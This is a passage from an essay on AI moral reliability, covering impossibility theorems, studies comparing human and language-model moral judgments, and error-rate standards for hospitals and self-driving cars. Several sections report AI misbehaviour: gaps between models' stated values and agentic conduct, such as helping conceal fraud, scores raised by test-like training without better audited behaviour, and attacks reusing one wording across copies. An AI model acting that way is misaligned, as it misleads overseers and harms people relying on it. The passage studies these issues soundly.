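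Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use similar mathematics but make a narrower claim. They don't try to show that people surpass every machine. They consider AI systems that can answer "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain, but any answer it gives is correct.
- A system is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. They may rely on a proof or on tests, and they may be mistaken.
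- A system is human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. If the system uses chance, any probability of solving the problem above zero is enough.

Their theorem is that no system has all three properties. The main example is the task of telling whether a program is "well-behaved", which means that it stops on every input. Take a system A that always gives some answer and doesn't use chance. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, which I will call Contrary, that contains a copy of A and has access to its own text. It works as follows:

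1. Contrary asks A whether Contrary is well-behaved.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", Contrary runs forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, Contrary stops.

If A answered that Contrary is "well-behaved", it would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so Contrary stops and is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can give this short proof, but A has to answer "don't know", because saying that Contrary isn't well-behaved would also be wrong. This means A isn't human-level.

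The trust condition is essential because the proof that Contrary stops assumes that A is accurate. If A is accurate but nobody has reason to think so, people may be unable to solve the problem either. If people trust A when it is inaccurate, their proof has a false premise, and Contrary may run forever.

The full proof also covers systems that use chance or sometimes never answer. Here the program receives another program P and a supposed record of A's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying P as well-behaved, the program runs P on that same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it stops. If A is accurate, the program always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly certified P. But an accurate A can never certify this program. If it did, someone could give the program its own text and the record of that certification, and its output would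 have to be the same as itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

The same conflict arises for finite problems. For any number T, there is a network of size T in which no route leads from one particular point to another. Someone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. In another version, A has to tell whether programs ever enter certain harmful states. This version assumes that A always finishes and doesn't enter those states itself.

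Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker requirement than accuracy. If the system says "halts" with some probability, the program's real probability of halting must be within 0.25 of that figure, and likewise for "does not halt". They prove that any system that meets this requirement and always finishes will always abstain on some program that halts with a probability of at least 99%. The requirement tolerates imprecision, but it must hold for every program, rather than limiting how often the system may be wrong across the programs it is likely to meet.

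### What the theorem means in practice

Panigrahy and Sharan point out that these are worst-case results and a system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They think the limits are still important to know because companies are spending so much money on reliable AI. They also suggest, more tentatively, that programs that query an AI system about themselves may not be far-fetched once such systems are general-purpose. Developers could train a new version of A to recognize Contrary, but some other program would then do the same thing to the new version.

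The mathematics of 2026 shows how little these limits can matter in practice. AI systems solved problems that had been open for decades. Aaronson reported that OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, and Romero reported that a researcher working with Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Both proofs have computer-checked versions. The systems are programs, so the theorems about what programs can't do apply to them, but incompleteness has not kept them behind human mathematicians. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel Prove that We Are Not Machines?*, had already written that Gödel's limits seem to have very little bearing on mathematical or computer practice. Lucas could consistently accept all this, because for each machine he needs only one sentence that it can't prove.

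Panigrahy and Sharan note that human reasoning is "resource-bounded and error-prone", and they don't argue that it is superior overall. Their theorem compares A with people who trust A, but another AI system could replace those people. If system B assumes that A is accurate, B can use the same short proof to show that Contrary stops. B will have trouble with a version of Contrary that contains B, but A may be able to solve that version if it assumes that B is accurate. So the important difference is between the system that Contrary consults and all other reasoners, human or machine.

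### Putting Alice in the system's place

Suppose a program sends Alice its own text and asks whether it will ever stop. If she replies "It will stop", the program runs forever. If she gives any other reply, or none by noon, it stops.

If Alice never makes false claims, she can't reply that the program will stop. She has to say she doesn't know, and the program then stops. Bob, who is watching and trusts Alice never to say anything false, can work this out in advance. This doesn't make him cleverer than Alice. If the program had consulted Bob instead, he would have had the same difficulty, and Alice could have predicted the result.

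Alice can also work out that the program will stop as long as she doesn't tell it so, and she can write this in her diary or whisper it to Bob. An AI system might similarly reach the right conclusion in its private notes and still have to answer "don't know", because the theorem applies to the answers it gives.

The two cases differ, though, because Contrary contains a complete copy of A. It can run the copy on the question Bob puts to A and get the same answer. Alice's program has no copy of her, so it has to contact her, and she can give Bob one answer and the program another. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to her, since it requires A to be something a programmer can include in a program.

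This exemption is rather limited. It depends on nobody having a program that gives Alice's answers, and it doesn't show that she can solve anything that machines can't. If somebody did write such a program, the theorem would apply to it. Alice does get some practical protection from not having been copied. An attacker with a copy of a model can privately try millions of questions until he finds one it gets wrong, whereas Alice would probably stop answering after a few dozen. That is a good reason to keep a model's weights secure, but it doesn't show that Alice's judgment is better than the model's.

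Alice doesn't have all three properties anyway. She sometimes makes false claims, so she isn't accurate. She isn't human-level either, because that would require her to solve every problem for which any human has a proof, and no individual can do that. People still trust Alice with some decisions, so moral reliability doesn't require the combination the theorem rules out.

### Physics and free will

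Penrose proposes that the mind could surpass algorithms because consciousness depends on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce. He suggests that these are quantum processes in the brain, perhaps in tiny structures called microtubules, and that understanding them may take a revolution in physics. Quantum mechanics as currently understood would not be enough. Quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones on some problems, but they can't compute anything that a Turing machine with enough time could not.

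If new physics included something non-computable, a defender of the impossibility argument would have to show that the brain uses it and that it makes people's moral judgments more reliable. Engineers might also use it in a machine. Lucas thought that a sufficiently complex machine might acquire a mind, but said that "it would cease to be a machine". Patients might reasonably not care what the device is called, as long as it treated them well. The argument would then apply only to machines that just run algorithms, and other machines would need to show what they can do in the same way as people.

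Free will is another possible exemption. Krajewski writes in Studia Semiotyczne that some people who argue from Gödel's theorem really want to prove that free will exists. But being free to choose doesn't make an agent choose correctly. For example, a judge who could have decided a case differently may still have decided it wrongly.

A defender might say that free choices are unpredictable, so nobody can construct a question that will defeat the person making them. Lucas accepts that he can't outsmart a machine insofar as it acts randomly, but he thinks random behaviour wouldn't convincingly imitate intelligence. Random behaviour wouldn't look intelligent in people either. If free choices respond to reasons instead, a defender still has to show that people respond to those reasons in a way no program could. Free will may well affect whether someone deserves blame for a mistake, but it doesn't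 reduce the harm to the victim.

### Judgment that nobody can write down as rules

A less abstract argument is that morality requires judgment, which nobody can reduce to rules. Byers and Schleifer, in *Mathematics, Morality & Machines* (2010), give the example of someone who has to choose between keeping a friend's secret and telling another person the truth. Rules support both options, so a good decision depends on comparing the situation with cases that are similar in some ways and different in others.

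Applying even a simple rule may require judgment. If a class of children agree that cruelty is always wrong, they still have to decide whether a teacher's punishment of a pupil was cruel. Byers and Schleifer think this kind of judgment is central to ethics and requires sensitivity to the whole situation. They conclude that machines can't do it, because judgment "is not an algorithmic, rule-based procedure".

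The description of moral judgment is convincing, but "rule" has two senses in the conclusion. A moral rule is something people can state and follow, such as "Keep your promises". A program's rules specify operations on data, such as multiplying two numbers and storing the result. Even if no list of moral rules covers every case, a program might give the right verdicts.

Being able to define something precisely is different from being able to compute it. It takes one sentence to say exactly what it means for a program to halt, yet no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Nobody has written down rules that separate all photographs of cats from all photographs of dogs, but computers can tell them apart very well. So even if people can't write judgment down as rules, it doesn't follow that judgment can't be computed. To show that, Byers and Schleifer would need something like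 the reduction in the guard's case, and they don't offer one.

They argue that an algorithm can work only in an area free of conflict and ambiguity. But a program needs clear instructions only for its own steps, and it can still handle a subject that contains conflicts. It can give some weight to keeping the secret and some to telling the truth, or report that the case is hard.

The argument was more persuasive when programmers had to write a machine's rules by hand. When a system learns from examples, training adjusts the numbers inside a network so that its outputs fit the examples better, and nobody has to explain what makes a punishment cruel. Byers and Schleifer were also convinced that computers would never match human linguistic competence, partly because no computer would have a young child's experiences. Language models have since learned to write fluently about almost anything,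 mostly from text. Their other example was bridge, where the best players notice tiny hesitations during the bidding. That may be hard for a machine, but interpreting a hesitation is the kind of skill one can learn from examples.

Learning doesn't remove every difficulty. A model might learn to recognize a cruel punishment by the pupil's crying, and then overlook a pupil who suffers quietly. The people who choose the examples may also have poor judgment. Children can pick up bad habits of judgment in the same ways, which is presumably why Byers and Schleifer want teachers to discuss cases with them.

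They may still be right that a machine's morality would be a "pallid reflection" of ours. A person can feel regret and apologize years later, and it matters to us that she means it. But this mainly concerns what a moral life involves, and a machine without such feelings could still be good at recognizing cruelty. If nobody can write the correct judgments down as rules, we can't check a teacher or a machine against a rulebook, but we can test both on the same cases.

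## How reliable human and machine moral judgments are when measured

Testing people and machines on the same cases requires a way to mark their answers. Sultan and colleagues could count their models' mistakes because each program in their test either stops on every input or doesn't. Moral dilemmas rarely have answers that everyone accepts, so researchers measure other things, such as whether a person or machine gives the same answer twice, whether irrelevant details change the answer, whether other people agree with it, and how good the reasons for it are.

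### What these measures show about being right

When a judge gives inconsistent answers, we can calculate the minimum number that are wrong. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. Suppose a judge considers 100 cases twice and reverses herself on 14 of them, having learned nothing new. If every case has a right answer, at least 14 of her 200 answers (7%) are wrong. The real figure may be much higher, because she may have been wrong both times about many of the other 86 cases. Consistency alone is very little evidence that judgments are correct, since a program that calls every act permissible never contradicts itself.

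*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model that became more decisive after training in moral argument, but whose judgment didn't improve. When the model was given each side's account of a conflict, it agreed with whoever was telling the story in 45% of cases before the training and 44% afterwards. It also became slightly more likely to accept a user's description of a situation without questioning it.

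Researchers can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions, and see whether the answers change. If they do, some are wrong, for the same reason as before. This test requires agreement about which details are irrelevant, but that is usually easier to reach than agreement about the verdict.

Agreement with other people is harder to interpret. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models chose the same option as human voters in 62% to 88% of dilemmas, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 77%. The other 23% aren't necessarily mistakes, because the voters may have been wrong. A model that always agreed with the majority would also have agreed when majorities approved of terrible things. Agreement is better evidence of reliability in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

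We can judge the quality of someone's reasoning without knowing the correct verdict, since two people can argue well for opposite conclusions. Good reasoning presumably makes a right answer more likely, but judging it doesn't measure how often the answers are right.

### How much human judgments vary

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that changing the order in which professional philosophers read pairs of moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected those of two comparison groups. One pair consisted of two famous trolley cases, in which someone saves five people either by switching the trolley toward one person or by pushing one into its path. The order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of them endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which objects to using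 harm as a means.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the order effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Overall, 24% rated pushing and switching as equally good or bad when they read about switching first, and 45% did so when they read about pushing first. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly, to match. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the figures were 26% and 56%, though there were only 99 of them and some saw a version with a trapdoor instead of a push.

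The experiment also tested whether wording changes people's choices, using a well-known problem in which a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Program A will save 200 people. Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths, so 600 people will die under Program A. In this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79% did when they read about people dying. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

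So at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other wording. The true share could be larger, because some might have switched in the opposite direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that measuring this properly requires giving both wordings to the same people. Since both programs save 200 people on average, perhaps neither choice is a mistake. But it is worrying if a choice about hundreds of lives depends on whether the wording is "saved" or "die".

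Some readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would give the two wordings different meanings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explains their result. Experts presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact, and choices moved toward an even split when people read a second problem with the opposite wording.

Thinking harder didn't help either. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest but were just as susceptible to order and wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems did no better. However, the study didn't replicate an earlier finding that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect.

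To test whether moral judgments are stable over time, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, then asked them again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", 49% of the ratings changed. Most of these changes were small, but 14% of the ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other, and 54% of the participants reversed at least one judgment. If every dilemma has a right answer, at least one judgment in each reversed pair was wrong, so at least 7% of all the judgments were wrong.

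Changing one's mind can be a good thing if there is a reason for it, but people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. People who changed an answer were also more likely than others to change it again in a third session. The participants earned a dollar per session for answering questions about imaginary people, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a real decision.

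Even experienced judges disagree a great deal about sentences. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge had 50 American federal judges propose sentences for the same 20 cases from identical files. For one extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Even if a range of sentences is reasonable here, it is hard to believe the range is this wide. A 1981 study also found disagreement among 208 federal judges, who unanimously chose prison in only three of 16 hypothetical cases.

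### How language models answer the same kinds of question

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how people and four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to the same dilemmas. The first experiment had 285 American participants and used 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). People often judge harm caused by action as worse than harm allowed by inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, and they recommended inaction more often, even when acting would have helped more people.

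The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. According to 404 Media, the gap between logically equivalent versions of a question was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. Both biases appeared again in an experiment with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in another with everyday conflicts from Reddit.

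All four models are now old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Anyone who approves of an action should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?". Huang measured departures from this pattern on a scale from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to +1, for one that always answers "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning turned off. Most of this (−0.70) was a bias toward the word "no", and the rest was a bias toward whichever answer was listed last.

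GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on this test, scoring −0.08 without reasoning. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied what each label meant and which came first. This revealed a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative answer, regardless of what it affirmed. Reasoning reduced some biases but not others. With maximum reasoning, Opus 5 showed only small biases of every kind, but it answered these dilemmas so decisively that the test could easily have missed a larger bias.

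The models did much better when they didn't have to pick one of two labels. When Huang asked them to rate how acceptable each option was, their ratings typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions of the question, on a scale from −1 to +1. When they could state a decision in their own words, they took a clear position in 97.5% of more than 23,000 responses, and these positions largely matched the ratings. So the models' judgments about these dilemmas seem fairly stable, but a yes-or-no question can distort them, which is still a problem for any system that acts on a one-word answer.

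Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect a model's answers. They concluded that previous claims about the moral judgments of language models were not well supported.

Irrelevant information in the prompt can also change models' answers substantially. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories about unrelated experiences, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. In difficult dilemmas, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given option by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Unpleasant stories also made Llama 3.2 about 30 points less likely to choose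 the decent option in clear cases like the hit-and-run. Llama 3.2 is tiny by current standards, and these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### How well models reason, and how well they seem to

*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning independently of the verdict reached. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma about an AI chess tutor, a good answer had to point out that students who relied on the tutor might stop thinking for themselves and do worse in a coming tournament. GPT-5 mini's answer made this connection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's didn't.

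The designers tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly by examining the reasoning the models produced before answering. On average, this reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Models that were better at mathematics or programming weren't noticeably better at meeting these criteria, and the largest model in a family often wasn't the best.

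To check that the criteria were fair, some of the philosophers wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and another group then argued for the opposite conclusions. The best answers from the two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. This suggests that the criteria don't favour either side. It also means that good human reasoning leaves out a lot of what the experts wanted to see. These scores aren't comparable with the models' percentages, because the designers calculated them differently, but a mark of 48% doesn't imply that a competent person would easily do better.

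*Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, compared people and models directly. On the kind of short, tidy moral stories that researchers usually use, six leading models generally reasoned better than people without philosophical training. On new stories written for the study, which buried the morally important facts among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people. Real situations are more like the new stories, because they also contain irrelevant details.

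People are often impressed by models' advice. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the New York Times column The Ethicist. Maier, who co-authored the omission bias study, told Dolan that this doesn't make the models' advice any sounder. He has a point, because someone who reads one answer can't tell that wording the question differently would have produced the opposite one.

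*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, makes a similar point by distinguishing moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained to UAB Reporter (2026) that performance means giving appropriate answers, while competence means giving them on the basis of the considerations that matter. A model may perform well on a famous dilemma because its training data included the dilemma and decades of commentary on it. The researchers therefore want to test models with new questions, worded in many ways, with some changes that should affect the answer and some that shouldn't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the party shouldn't affect the answer.

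May doesn't think current models have moral competence, though he says future ones might. His standard is sensible for deciding whether to let a model allocate organs for transplant, because a model that responds to the right reasons is more likely to cope with cases its testers never thought of. But it is demanding enough that people who presumably have some moral competence can fall short of it. The philosophers whose choices depended on whether the wording was "saved" or "die" weren't responding only to the considerations that matter.

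### Comparing people with models

Ranking all these figures together would be a mistake. A person who changes her answer after a week has had time to forget, reflect or talk to a friend. A model that answers the same question differently in separate conversations has done none of these things, and its answers may differ only because its developers build some randomness into how it chooses words. There is also no way to compare judges who disagree about prison sentences with models that overlook considerations in a chess dilemma.

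In the fairest comparison, Cheung and colleagues gave people and four models the same dilemmas with the same changes of wording, and the people were clearly more consistent. This result holds for those models and tasks, but Huang didn't test people in the same way, so it isn't clear how newer models compare. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) says it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people.

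The results differ for problems about saving or losing lives. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the safe option under both wordings, so the wording had almost no effect. In people, the wording usually shifts choices by about 50 percentage points, close to the 47 points that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers. But when the prompt named this psychological effect, the wording shifted the model's choices by 62 points in the classic problem and 79 in new ones. The model may have learned how people behave in this experiment and imitated them once it recognized the setup.

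Without that hint, gpt-oss-120B was more consistent than the philosophers. That doesn't make it wiser, since it would have been just as consistent if it had always chosen the safe option when that option was clearly worse. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make this point more generally in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a simple ranking. People were less affected by whether an answer was phrased as "yes" or "no", and were better at finding what matters in a messy story. Some models did better on tidy stories and on one famous problem that tests the effect of wording. On several of these tests, both people and models did badly enough to warrant a second opinion.

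### Where the failures come from

None of these failures needs a theorem to explain it. The dilemmas are a few sentences long and usually offer two options, so nobody has to search through billions of plans or work out whether a program will stop. Gödel's theorem doesn't explain why an answer depends on which case came first. Extra time didn't make the philosophers any less influenced by the order or wording of the cases, though lack of time may encourage people and machines to take shortcuts.

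Training partly explains the models' biases. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version its developers had trained as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. The version without this further training didn't, and neither did one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier finds it paradoxical that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave well. They may have arisen because people who rate a chatbot's answers one at a time can't see that the answers contradict each other.

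Engineers can work on these biases, whereas no program could completely eliminate undecidability. A program can ask a model a question in both orders and refer the case to a person if the answers conflict, much as Sultan and colleagues treated disagreement as "unknown". Organizations can similarly have two people judge a case separately. Comparing answers catches mistakes that depend on the wording, but not those that every version of the question produces.

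### Judging well and acting well

An agent can judge well and still act badly. Many people who sincerely believe that lying is wrong still lie, and some experiments suggest that trivial circumstances affect behavior. Shaw and colleagues mention studies in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics question how much such experiments prove. Shaw and colleagues also cite research from 2025 that found a gap between language models' stated values and the values their actions reflect.

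A model that gives excellent advice about whether to report a colleague's fraud might therefore help conceal fraud when working as an agent with access to a company's accounts. Most of the studies above couldn't detect this. Even in the MoReBench dilemmas that cast the model as an agent, it only has to reason about what to do.

Better judgment can sometimes lead to better conduct. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained some of Anthropic's older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on one test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas, even though it had practised giving advice rather than resisting temptation. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

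Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful, because it improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits of their behaviour. This makes the success of the advice training more impressive, but it also shows that a good score can be misleading if nobody knows how a model achieved it.

Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, since some kinds of training can carry over to new situations even if many don't. But neither good answers to moral questions nor good conduct in one kind of test is enough to show how a model will behave elsewhere. To find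 out whether a model will follow a patient's wishes when it manages her medication, a hospital has to test it on that task, with the tools, instructions and pressures it will have on the ward.

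## What standard of moral reliability to demand of AI

A hospital that tests a program on its own wards still has to decide what result is good enough. The standard in the impossibility arguments is that a program makes no errors. The hospital could instead require the program to match the average person, to match a competent and careful person, or to do better than whatever would otherwise handle the cases. It could also set a maximum error rate and have the program pass doubtful cases to someone else.

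### Five standards

The case for requiring no errors is that under any other standard, the hospital accepts in advance that its program will harm some patients, which would be hard to explain to one of them. But if the hospital rejects a program that is wrong once in 10,000 cases, all the cases go back to the staff. If they are wrong more often, more patients come to harm. The UK government's consultation on self-driving vehicles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), treats perfection as an ideal, not a requirement. It endorses a road safety strategy on which deaths and serious injuries are not inevitable, but calls it unrealistic to expect self-driving vehicles to have no collisions.

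Matching the average person is much easier. A program that beats the average will reduce errors if it takes over cases from everybody, but it may not if it takes over only from the best people. Suppose 90 careful drivers have one crash each over a long period, and ten drivers who drink have 21 each. That makes 300 crashes, an average of three per driver. A self-driving car that would have two crashes in that period beats the average, and giving one to every driver would cut the total to 200. But if only the careful drivers buy it, their crashes rise from 90 to 180. The average is also a poor standard when most people do badly, as they do on some tests of moral judgment.

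Comparing the machine with a competent and careful person sets a standard that excludes drunk drivers. Courts already use a similar standard to decide whether a doctor was negligent. But nobody has defined "competent and careful" exactly. In workshops for the UK government, members of the public could easily describe careful driving, for example as anticipating hazards, but they often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. A list of things that careful people do may also miss faults that only machines have. For example, a machine might mistake a picture of a child on the back of a bus for a real child, which driving examiners don't test for in learners.

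One standard is to compare a program with the best available alternative, since a program that is worse than a good doctor may still be far better than no doctor. In a village two days from the nearest clinic, a program that misjudges 8% of urgent cases could save many lives. The same program would be unacceptable in a city hospital whose doctors misjudge 3%. This standard fits what patients care about, but it depends on which alternatives somebody has chosen to provide. If a health service stopped paying for a village's doctors, the program there would meet the standard more easily without having improved.

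A stated error rate can be checked. A hospital might allow a program one wrong answer in 1,000 urgent cases and let it refer up to 10% of cases to a doctor. Without the limit on referrals, the program could meet the standard by referring every case. The hospital can also set a lower error rate where more is at stake. But it needs some basis for the number, most obviously how well competent people do and what else the hospital could use. A single rate also counts a missed sprain and a missed heart attack equally.

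A sensible requirement will therefore combine several of these standards. The required level of reliability can be based on how well competent, careful people do, and a comparison with the alternatives can show whether insisting on that level would do more harm than good.

### Judging people and machines side by side

*Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, considers how to compare machines with people, starting with a moral version of Turing's test. An interrogator discusses morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't tell which is which. In another version, the interrogator reads pairs of descriptions, one of a person's action and one of a machine's.

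A machine could fail these tests by being noticeably better than the person. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore also proposed a comparative test, in which a judge decides which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if the judge doesn't choose it more often than the person. They worried that this test might still be too lenient, because people may expect more of a machine than of each other.

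That worry is reasonable even if machines deserve no special treatment. The comparative test measures how often the machine does worse, but not by how much. A machine that behaved slightly better than the person in 90 comparisons and appallingly in the other ten would pass easily.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the moral Turing test measures how well a machine talks about morality, not how well it acts. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, also find the test insufficient. They prefer verification, which requires designers to build a transparent system that explicitly represents the norms behind its decisions. This standard is attractive for a drug pump with a dose limit, but much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote its norms into the program one by one.

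Neither objection rules out comparing people and machines by their behavior. A hospital can check whether a nurse and a program each followed a patient's wishes without asking either about autonomy.

### When a machine's errors are all alike

An overall error rate doesn't show who suffers from the errors. Suppose a health service has to decide in a million cases whether a patient needs urgent care. People are wrong in 5% of cases, and their errors are independent of one another. A program is wrong in only 2% of cases, but it misjudges all 20,000 patients who describe their symptoms through an interpreter, and no one else.

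| Who decides | Errors among 20,000 patients with interpreters | Errors among 980,000 other patients | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |
| The program | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Three people, by majority vote | 145 | 7,105 | 7,250 |
| The program, with one person deciding the interpreter cases | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If every error does the same harm, replacing one person with the program prevents 60% of the harm. But errors may do more harm to patients with interpreters, who could find it harder to complain or to return if their symptoms get worse. If an error harms them more than about 2.6 times as much as it harms other patients, the program does more total harm than people do.

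Even if the program does less harm in total, it distributes the harm very unfairly. For patients with interpreters, the chance of a wrong decision rises from 5% to 100%, while for everybody else it falls to zero. The health service could hardly justify this by pointing to the average, especially since it could assign the interpreter cases to people.

A patient can more easily get a wrong decision corrected when errors are independent. If a doctor wrongly sends her home, she can see another, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. Another copy of the program would give her the same wrong answer. Independence is also why three people voting make fewer errors than the program, although voting takes three times as much work. Real doctors share textbooks and prejudices, so their errors aren't fully independent, and a second opinion helps less than it does in this example.

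The health service can, however, correct the program much more easily than it can correct people. Once somebody notices the pattern, the service can add a single rule that sends the interpreter cases to a person, which leaves only 1,000 errors. No single rule would remove the 50,000 human errors, because they are scattered.

The pattern may go unnoticed for a long time. When a doctor makes a mistake, a colleague may remember a similar patient whom the doctor treated correctly. The program treats all patients with interpreters alike, so there is no such case to compare. If the records don't show who used an interpreter, an auditor will see an acceptable error rate of 2% and nothing to explain it.

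The program's error rate also depends heavily on which patients come in. If the share with interpreters rises from 2% to 6%, the same program would make 60,000 errors in a million cases, while the people it replaced would still make about 50,000.

### Reasons to demand more of machines

Copies of a program share their errors, which is a good reason to ask more of a program than of one doctor. If a program takes over a million cases that people used to decide, a lower error rate still means fewer errors. Scale adds to the harm when the program also makes decisions that nobody made before, or when many errors at once do more harm than the same errors spread out. For example, a city can cope if one ambulance in 50 goes to the wrong address each day, but it would be much worse if every ambulance went to the wrong address on one day in 50.

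Shared errors are a reason to set a maximum error rate for each important kind of case, as well as an overall maximum. They are also a reason to introduce a program in a few places first and to have people, or a different program, check some of its decisions.

Attackers make errors more dangerous. A fraudster who finds wording that makes one copy of a program approve a false insurance claim can use it on every copy, perhaps thousands of times in a night. A low error rate on ordinary cases doesn't protect against this. Con artists deceive people as well, but usually have to do so one at a time.

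The sensible requirement here is that a successful attack take at least a set amount of effort. An insurer could require that skilled testers with full access to the program fail to defeat it within a month, and that the system stop for a human check when it receives many similar claims. Makers of safes already state how long a safe will resist someone with particular tools, without promising that nobody will ever open it.

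Responsibility is often harder to assign when a machine makes the mistake. If a hospital's program gives bad advice, the hospital may blame the developer, the developer may blame the hospital's settings, and both may blame the nurse who followed the advice. A patient who can't get compensation or even an explanation is worse off than she would be after the same mistake by a surgeon. That is a reason to accept fewer errors from the program, but a better reason to decide beforehand who will answer for them. The UK's draft principles for self-driving vehicles do this by making a regulated body responsible for keeping each vehicle in compliance.

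A machine's makers also choose its design. As with the infusion pump, they have little excuse for errors they could have prevented cheaply, even if the machine already does better than people.

How much a hospital should spend on making a program more reliable depends on what the next improvement achieves. Suppose that halving the program's error rate always costs £1 million, and that it will decide a million cases. Going from 2% to 1% prevents 10,000 errors, at £100 each. Once the program makes only two errors in a million cases, halving the rate prevents one error for the same £1 million. That may be worth paying if the error would kill someone. The next halving prevents half an error on average, and at some point the money would save more lives elsewhere in the hospital.

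All four considerations support holding a machine to a stricter standard than people meet, because its errors are more harmful or easier to prevent. A hospital should therefore accept a lower error rate from a machine. But none of them justifies demanding perfection as long as somebody has to make the decision and the people who would otherwise make it are also sometimes wrong.

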